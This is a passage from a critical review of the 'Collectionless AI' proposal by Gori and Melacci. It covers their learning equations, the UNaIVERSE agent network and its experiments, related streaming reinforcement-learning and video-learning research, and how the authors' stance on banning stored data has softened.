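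After the change, the costates accumulate the effects of past errors instead of future ones. In a network without a recurrent state, this produces gradient descent with momentum, a standard method in which each step follows a running average of recent adjustments. Melacci and colleagues trained several kinds of network with their equations and with standard software, and the weights matched to within rounding error. For recurrent networks, they recovered backpropagation through time in two ways, either by giving the network a whole sequence in a single step or by storing every state and streaming the sequence again in reverse. Both require access to the whole sequence, which a collectionless agent can't store.

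In the version that obeys the rules, the costates take only as much memory as the state and the weights, about a million numbers for the 1,000-unit network, compared with a billion for real-time recurrent learning. But this version no longer guarantees an optimal solution. Betti and Gori conjecture that their sign-changed equations still reduce the error when signals take time to cross the network, but they prove it only in the limit where signals travel infinitely fast. Melacci and colleagues add that the method does not solve catastrophic forgetting and suits streams that change gradually.

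Gori proposes additional gates that switch neurons and learning on and off, and proves that some setting of these gates always makes the neurons' costates shrink. This keeps the costates bounded, but it doesn't show that the agent learns, since switching off both the neurons and the error term also keeps them bounded. His paper has no experiments. Betti and Gori tested a network of five neurons, which followed a sine wave and then a less predictable signal pieced together from waves and flat stretches. They reversed the signs of all the equations at intervals, not just the signs of the costate equations.

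### The Siena group's experiments

*UNaIVERSE* (Melacci, Di Maio and colleagues, 2025) describes four learning tests on the group's network for human and artificial agents. In each test, a teacher agent streams lessons to a student.

| Task | What the student receives | How it fits the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify handwritten digits | Batches of labelled images | The teacher holds the collection | Error falls from 0.93 to 0.26 in 90 seconds, or to 0.14 in 180 |
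| Repeat a definition of "cat" | One token at a time | No window of past data | No score given |
| Reproduce signals | One value at a time, with a cue for which signal it is | No window of past data | No score given |
| Recognize three animals | Pictures of one animal per lesson | The teacher holds the collection | No score given |

The digit test used only 500 labelled images, 50 per class. After each lesson the students took an exam, and the best student labelled more images for the others to learn from. The starting error of 0.93 is about what guessing among ten digits would produce. The student attended six lessons from the teacher and six from the best student in 90 seconds, and 13 of each in 180 seconds.

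The student clearly learned, but it did so by rereading data that someone else stored, which the proposal permits. The test also lacks two useful comparisons. A conventional network trained on the same 500 images would show how much performance is lost by learning online. A student that ignores its classmates would show the benefit of learning from the best student. The software includes such a role, but Melacci and colleagues give no result for it, so that benefit is unknown.

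The "cat" and signal tests are much stricter. In the "cat" test, the teacher repeats the Wikipedia definition many times, and the student learns to predict each token while seeing only the previous one. It must then produce the whole text from its own predictions. This requires memory in the state and weights, because the same word can appear in several places with different words after it. Success would show that the student can recite this text, but not that it can write a new one.

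The signal test uses Hamiltonian Learning and ends with an exam on general features such as amplitude. It comes closest to the one-sample challenge of 2023, which Gori and Melacci knew of no learner having met. Without a score, the test doesn't show whether the challenge has been met.

In the animal test, the teacher teaches two students about albatrosses, cheetahs and giraffes in separate lessons, then tests them on all three. One student is an ordinary network and the other has units designed to resist forgetting. Melacci and colleagues describe the second as better at remembering, but again give no figures. Three classes would be an easy test of forgetting anyway.

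### Learning to act from a stream

The best independent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its early algorithms learned from each experience and then discarded it. When researchers combined these algorithms with deep networks, they began storing experience, commonly the last million steps, and training on random samples of it.

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) cut the storage of three standard algorithms of this kind to a single step. They tested them on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, trying 30 configurations for each task and keeping the best. Typical performance was close to that of random actions. The algorithms also did poorly with small and moderate stores, and learned reliably only with large ones.

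Elsayed and colleagues then made streaming work with a set of fairly simple changes, which they call Stream-X. It rescales inputs and rewards using running averages, keeps the signals inside the network within a steady range, and starts the network with few active connections. It also limits each change to a weight. If u is the change that the learning algorithm proposes for a weight w, Stream-X first updates a record r of recent proposals and then divides by it:

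$$r_{\text{new}}=\max(|u|,\;\beta\,r_{\text{old}}),\qquad \Delta w=\frac{\alpha\,u}{r_{\text{new}}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here Δw is the change made to the weight, β (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly the record fades, α is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. No weight can move by more than α in one step, however surprising the experience. This limit protects a streaming learner, which can't average a surprising experience with others in a batch.

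Stream-X often matched the algorithms that use large data stores, using one configuration per algorithm for all tasks. One version learned the game Pong from the screen on a microcontroller, and another learned on a walking robot with a camera. The program keeps only running summaries, not past steps. These summaries include the averages, the record r and a fading sum of recent adjustments, and the program overwrites them as it goes. The method therefore appears to obey all three rules. This is much stronger evidence for Gori and Melacci's claim than anything their own group has published.

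However, it took 200 million frames per Atari game, or about 39 days of play at the normal 60 frames a second. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) still describe streaming agents as "notoriously sample-inefficient". They reduce this inefficiency by also training the agent to predict its own future internal representations, so that it learns more from each frame before discarding it. Robots using streaming methods have learned to reach for targets and to navigate from scratch, but walking on four legs and handling objects are harder, according to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026).

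Retention is also a weak point. When Elsayed and colleagues repeatedly changed the friction of the floor under a simulated robot, their agent recovered each time and did better than two conventional algorithms. But it may just have relearned quickly rather than remembered. Cossu and colleagues compared methods built for fast adaptation with methods built for retention, and found that neither kind managed both.

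Agents may be able to learn from a much smaller store of data. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) compresses old experience into chains of linked summaries. On a pinball task and 12 Atari games, this method performs as well as the usual million-step buffer with 10 to 50 times less storage. It still stores data, which Gori and Melacci's proposal rules out, but the results suggest that most of what agents now store is redundant.

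### Learning to see from a stream

The group was originally interested in vision, where progress has been slower. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023), Carreira and colleagues joined videos into long streams and trained networks on them in order, without batches or shuffling. With suitable pre-training, these networks performed as well as one that saw shuffled frames one at a time. The researchers also found that momentum made learning worse, because successive adjustments on video already point in much the same direction. This is a difficulty for Hamiltonian Learning, which in the simplest case becomes gradient descent with momentum, although a high enough η removes the momentum.

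*Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) reports that three methods of learning from video all did worse on sequential data than on shuffled data. All three improved when they used only the part of each adjustment that differed in direction from recent adjustments. Nilaksh and colleagues use a similar correction for their agents.

Three years after Gori and Melacci's proposal, most of this work still relies on short windows, which they tolerate as a transition. *Memory Storyboard* (2025) limits memory and feeds the network batches of consecutive frames from first-person video. *I Have a Stream* (2026) slides a window along the video so that each batch overlaps the last, and rejects learning from one frame at a time as "an overly restrictive setting".

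### The case for keeping the data

Prabhu and colleagues raise a different objection in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), arguing that storage is cheap and that computation is the real limit for many uses. Their program passes each image through a pre-trained network, stores the resulting description with its label, and classifies a new image by finding the most similar descriptions. It never retrains the network, so it can't forget what it learned earlier. On a stream of 39 million photographs in 712 classes, it did better than methods that used far more computation.

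Storing 39 million descriptions at 2 kilobytes each would take 78 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The design also makes it easy to delete a person's examples, provided that the pre-trained network never learned from them. Removing the influence of those examples from a collectionless agent is very hard.

But Prabhu and colleagues' argument is about cost, whereas Gori and Melacci want to ban storage mainly because of who might control or steal the data. They fear a searchable file of everything an agent has seen, even if it is cheap to keep. Small devices may also lack room for such a file. A million Atari frames at the usual reduced size of 84 by 84 pixels take about 7 gigabytes, thousands of times the working memory of the microcontroller that learned Pong. The objection is therefore strong for a company with a data centre, but much weaker for small devices and private homes.

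### The difference in scale

Models trained on collections now write software, hold conversations on almost any subject and solve research problems in mathematics. In the Siena group's strictest language test, an agent has to recite one definition, while Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens. Elsayed and colleagues' agents achieve far more, but they learn one game or one kind of movement at a time. Even on UNaIVERSE, the agents that chat or describe pictures run on models such as Microsoft's Phi-3, which learned from large collections before they joined.

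A new method does not have to match the best existing systems, but it should show signs of improving with experience. Developers of language models can estimate in advance how much adding data and computation will reduce the error, which helped persuade companies to pay for larger models. The closest evidence of this kind in the UNaIVERSE tests is the digit student's error after 90 and 180 seconds, but both figures come from the same 500 labelled images.

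## How the authors' position changed and how others responded

In 2023 Gori and Melacci hoped that vast numbers of small agents would outdo the largest data collections. Two years later Gori conceded that such agents could not match the broad knowledge of models trained on the web, and his group built a network that those models can join. The group still wants machines that learn without recording what they perceive, but it no longer expects them to replace models trained on stored data. Other researchers have hardly responded in print.

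### The conference version

The proposal changed little in its first year. Gori presented the restriction on storage in a talk in Lucca in April 2024. That August, in "An Introduction to Cognidynamics", Gori again called for agents that learn throughout their lives without storing what they take in from their surroundings.

The peer-reviewed version followed in 2025, at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. Its abstract keeps the central rule, that agents learn from a stream "without the privilege of recording" it, but Gori and Melacci softened some of the claims around it. In 2023 they wrote that their approach "will likely reduce" the concentration of power, and in 2025 that it "might". They also acknowledge that the proposal "recovers largely known notions" from outside the current mainstream. This is fair, since early reinforcement learning algorithms also discarded each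 experience after learning from it. Gori and Melacci mainly add the strictness of the ban on storing data and the political case for it.

The new abstract doesn't mention rogue AI, which came up near the start of the old one, or the explicit ban on storing internal representations. The ban probably still applies, since abstracts leave out a lot and the text and signal tests that the group described later in 2025 still avoided backpropagation through time, which stores past states.

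### A place for models trained on the web

In November 2025 Gori made the case to a wider audience in *Reinventing AI*, an opinion column for Communications of the ACM. Computing moved from mainframes to personal computers and then to the cloud, and he suggests that it may now return to small devices with their own intelligence. He had made a similar argument that May in a talk, *The Collectionless AI Universe* (IMT Lucca, 2025). The column still contrasts animals with machines that record everything, but it doesn't list rules or set a limit on memory.

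Gori grants in the column that an agent running on a phone can't match the "universal knowledge" of models that have had access to the whole web. He proposes that people use both. They could consult a cloud model for knowledge about the world and keep confidential matters with the agent on the phone.

This works well when a question is clearly general or clearly private, but many questions are both. Understanding a biopsy report, for example, takes a lot of medical knowledge. The phone agent either does without that knowledge or asks a cloud model, which means disclosing part of the report. It could remove the name and date first, but Gori doesn't discuss how an agent would decide what to reveal.

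In the column, Gori also considers moving modules trained by current methods onto the small agents, which would let a collectionless agent inherit weights from a conventional model. He objects that the modules need too much computation and energy, but he doesn't call the transfer a breach of principle. If computation and energy are his only objection, it will weaken as small models improve. Phi-3, the model in the group's own UNaIVERSE chatroom, is already small enough to run on a phone.

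Gori points to Titans as a technical direction to pursue. In this design, a memory module keeps adjusting its weights while the model runs, and so learns what to memorize and what to forget. This is close to the kind of memory he and Melacci asked for in 2023, although a Titans model is first trained in the ordinary way on a collection of text.

Gori also reports that researchers are building artificial environments out of language models, so that agents can develop faster than they would in the real world. Such an environment could satisfy the first rule of 2023, because it would reach the agent as a stream. But it would come from a model that learned from a collection, which somebody would still have to gather, and the agent would probably pick up that model's errors and biases. This differs greatly from the group's 2021 challenge, in which machines were to learn from their own surroundings.

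### How UNaIVERSE works

Gori and Melacci announced the group's first platform, NARNIAN ("NAtuRe iNspired Intelligent AgeNts"), on 21 March 2025. The University of Siena's *The NARNIAN Project* compares the platform's role to that of fixed datasets in ordinary machine learning, because researchers can use it to train and test agents as the agents interact over time. NARNIAN was already open to every other machine learning technology.

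UNaIVERSE followed later that year. Melacci and colleagues want it to turn the web from a network of documents into a network of agents, some human and some artificial. It is peer-to-peer, meaning every participant can both make and answer requests. Two agents exchange encrypted messages directly, without a company's server in between, unless a firewall or similar obstacle forces them to use a relay.

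An artificial agent has two main parts. Its processor turns inputs into outputs and can be almost any piece of Python code, such as a neural network, a planning program or a pre-trained language model. Its behaviour determines which task it performs at each moment. Much of the behaviour comes from the World that the agent has joined, a World being a community with its own rules. Joining one takes four steps:

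1. The owner, who may be a person or an organization, creates an account and obtains a token that identifies the agent.
2. The agent contacts the World and sends a profile of its skills and past achievements.
3. The World checks the profile, assigns the agent a role, and sends the actions and rules that go with it.
4. The agent moves to the World's private network, where it can connect to the other members.

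The rules are a state machine, a list of situations and the actions that lead from one to another. For example, in the World where agents learn to classify digits, a student waits until a teacher engages it and goes back to waiting if the teacher disconnects.

An agent can belong to only one World at a time, but it can leave for another and take on a new role there. It can also deal with agents outside its World through a separate connection. The World's creator supplies each role as program code, which a joining agent loads automatically. This saves the agents' owners a lot of programming, but they have to trust the creator's code.

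Melacci and colleagues want the owner of private data, or an agent acting for the owner, to authorize access to it. The owner could set finer conditions than a website can with robots.txt, a file that asks web crawlers to stay away from certain pages. But permission only controls who receives the data. A recipient can still keep a copy, because the platform doesn't restrict what an agent contains.

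The network's data streams are strictly collectionless, because each holds a single sample that the next one overwrites. But the agents at either end can store what they like. In one demonstration, an agent sends pictures to three image models and saves all their answers in a file.

### What remains central

Everyone enters UNaIVERSE through a root server. The company behind the network therefore overstates what Melacci and colleagues built when it promises "no central servers and no data collection" in its profile for the AI Startup Summit. The root server issues temporary identity tokens. Agents attach a token to every message, and recipients check it themselves, so the messages don't pass through the root server. But because the tokens expire, whoever runs the server could shut an account out of the network by refusing to issue new ones. The benefit is that every agent has an identifiable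 owner who is responsible for what it does.

A World also tracks its members and collects statistics about them, and Melacci and colleagues envisage people and agents within it who record events, judge performance and enforce the rules. In November 2025 the researchers were still designing the statistics that a World must save, which need not include the video or text that members exchange. But they class a World as a special kind of agent, and an agent that logs events for later use comes very close to what the second rule of 2023 forbids.

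The creator of a World can also choose who enters and what role each member has. Members of a popular World would therefore depend on its creator somewhat as users of a social network depend on the company that runs it. But they could leave and take their agents with them.

### How far the position has moved

The 2023 rules began, "Data collections are banned." In the UNaIVERSE report, Melacci and colleagues describe Collectionless AI as an effort to reduce reliance on large, centralized datasets, with agents that learn "possibly without storing raw sensory streams". They end by calling for methods that might emphasize interactions over time "alongside data collections".

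Some of this change could be temporary. Gori and Melacci already accepted sliding windows as a temporary measure in 2023, and the UNaIVERSE report describes intelligence moving gradually from the cloud to small devices. But a window of a few seconds is a minor exception compared with a model pre-trained on the web. The group has not said when, or at what level of performance, agents should stop depending on such models, so the transition could last indefinitely.

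The group still largely follows the ban on storing data in its own experiments, including the conference version and the text and signal tests. NARNIAN was open to every kind of model several months before the softer wording appeared in November, which suggests that the group never meant to impose the ban on everyone who used its platforms. It seems to treat the ban as a rule for one line of research, which can run on the same network as conventional AI.

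In 2023, Gori and Melacci wanted to go in "exactly the opposite direction" from large language models. Gori has since retreated on what he expects collectionless agents to replace, and now expects people to keep using the companies' models for general knowledge. This makes the proposal easier to believe, but it weakens the political case, because the companies would keep an important source of their power.

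### Signs of use

UNaIVERSE is now also a company, UNaIVERSE s.r.l., a spin-off of the University of Siena. The company promises "100% data ownership" on its website, *The new Web for Human-AI Agents*, which is aimed at industrial firms that want to run agents inside their own private networks. It made a similar pitch in a talk at the AI Startup Summit in May 2026. A manufacturer with trade secrets is a plausible customer, but it may be happy to store all its data as long as the data stays in the building, so sales to such firms would show demand for private AI more than for collectionless learning. The website gives no user numbers.

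A research grant notice from the University of Siena shows some outside interest in related work. Under agreements with the company Villanova S.p.A., Melacci supervises research that adapts small language models through federated learning and runs pilots with people and AI agents, including public administration services for citizens. It is unclear whether the pilots use UNaIVERSE. Small language models are normally pre-trained, so the project is closer to the combination that Gori now recommends than to the original ban.

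### Critics, citations and a planned manifesto

In 2023 Gori and Melacci thanked eleven people for discussions and especially for criticisms of how they had formulated the principle. Among them were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Vincenzo Lomonaco, who works on continual learning. Three others, Alessandro Betti, Marcello Pelillo and Fabio Roli, had co-written the 2021 challenge to computer vision researchers. Gori and Melacci didn't describe the criticisms, so readers can't tell from the paper whether they concerned the ban itself or only its wording.

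The UNaIVERSE report names 24 researchers who have been preparing a manifesto on decentralized AI. They include Lomonaco as well as the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the computer scientist Alex Pentland. The manifesto does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. If it does appear, it may be weak evidence of support for the ban, since a person can favour decentralized AI without objecting to stored data.

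Web searches turn up no published rebuttal of the proposal and no citation that is clearly independent of the Siena group, although a full citation index might list some. The group's own later papers cite it regularly. *LTLZinc* (2025), a framework for testing continual learning and reasoning about events over time, cites the conference version, but Melacci appears to be one of its authors. The studies of memorization, safety and replay that count against parts of the proposal address other questions and are not replies to Gori and Melacci.

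This lack of response is weak evidence about the merits of the idea. Reviewers accepted the paper and a major computing magazine ran Gori's column, so some people outside the group thought the idea worth publishing. A position paper without an algorithm or experiment gives critics little to test, and researchers who already study learning from streams can continue their work without taking a side on the proposed ban on storing data.

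### Two similar proposals

Other researchers have independently reached parts of the same view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, in streams of experience that may last for years.

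Silver and Sutton don't object to stored data, however. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that was given about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They value this experience because it can be far more plentiful than human data, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the system keeps it. They also imagine a health agent that follows a person's sleep, exercise and diet for many months through wearable devices, and they don't forbid it to keep the readings, as Gori and Melacci would.

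Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues share the emphasis on small devices. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (2024), they describe a network of agents that learn throughout their lives on phones, robots and other local machines, and share what they learn. Together, the agents would know more than any one of them and could pick up new tasks faster. This closely resembles Gori and Melacci's hope that agents will teach one another. But Soltoggio and colleagues want the local devices to store data as well as do the computing, so their design allows a small collection on every device while removing the need for a central one.
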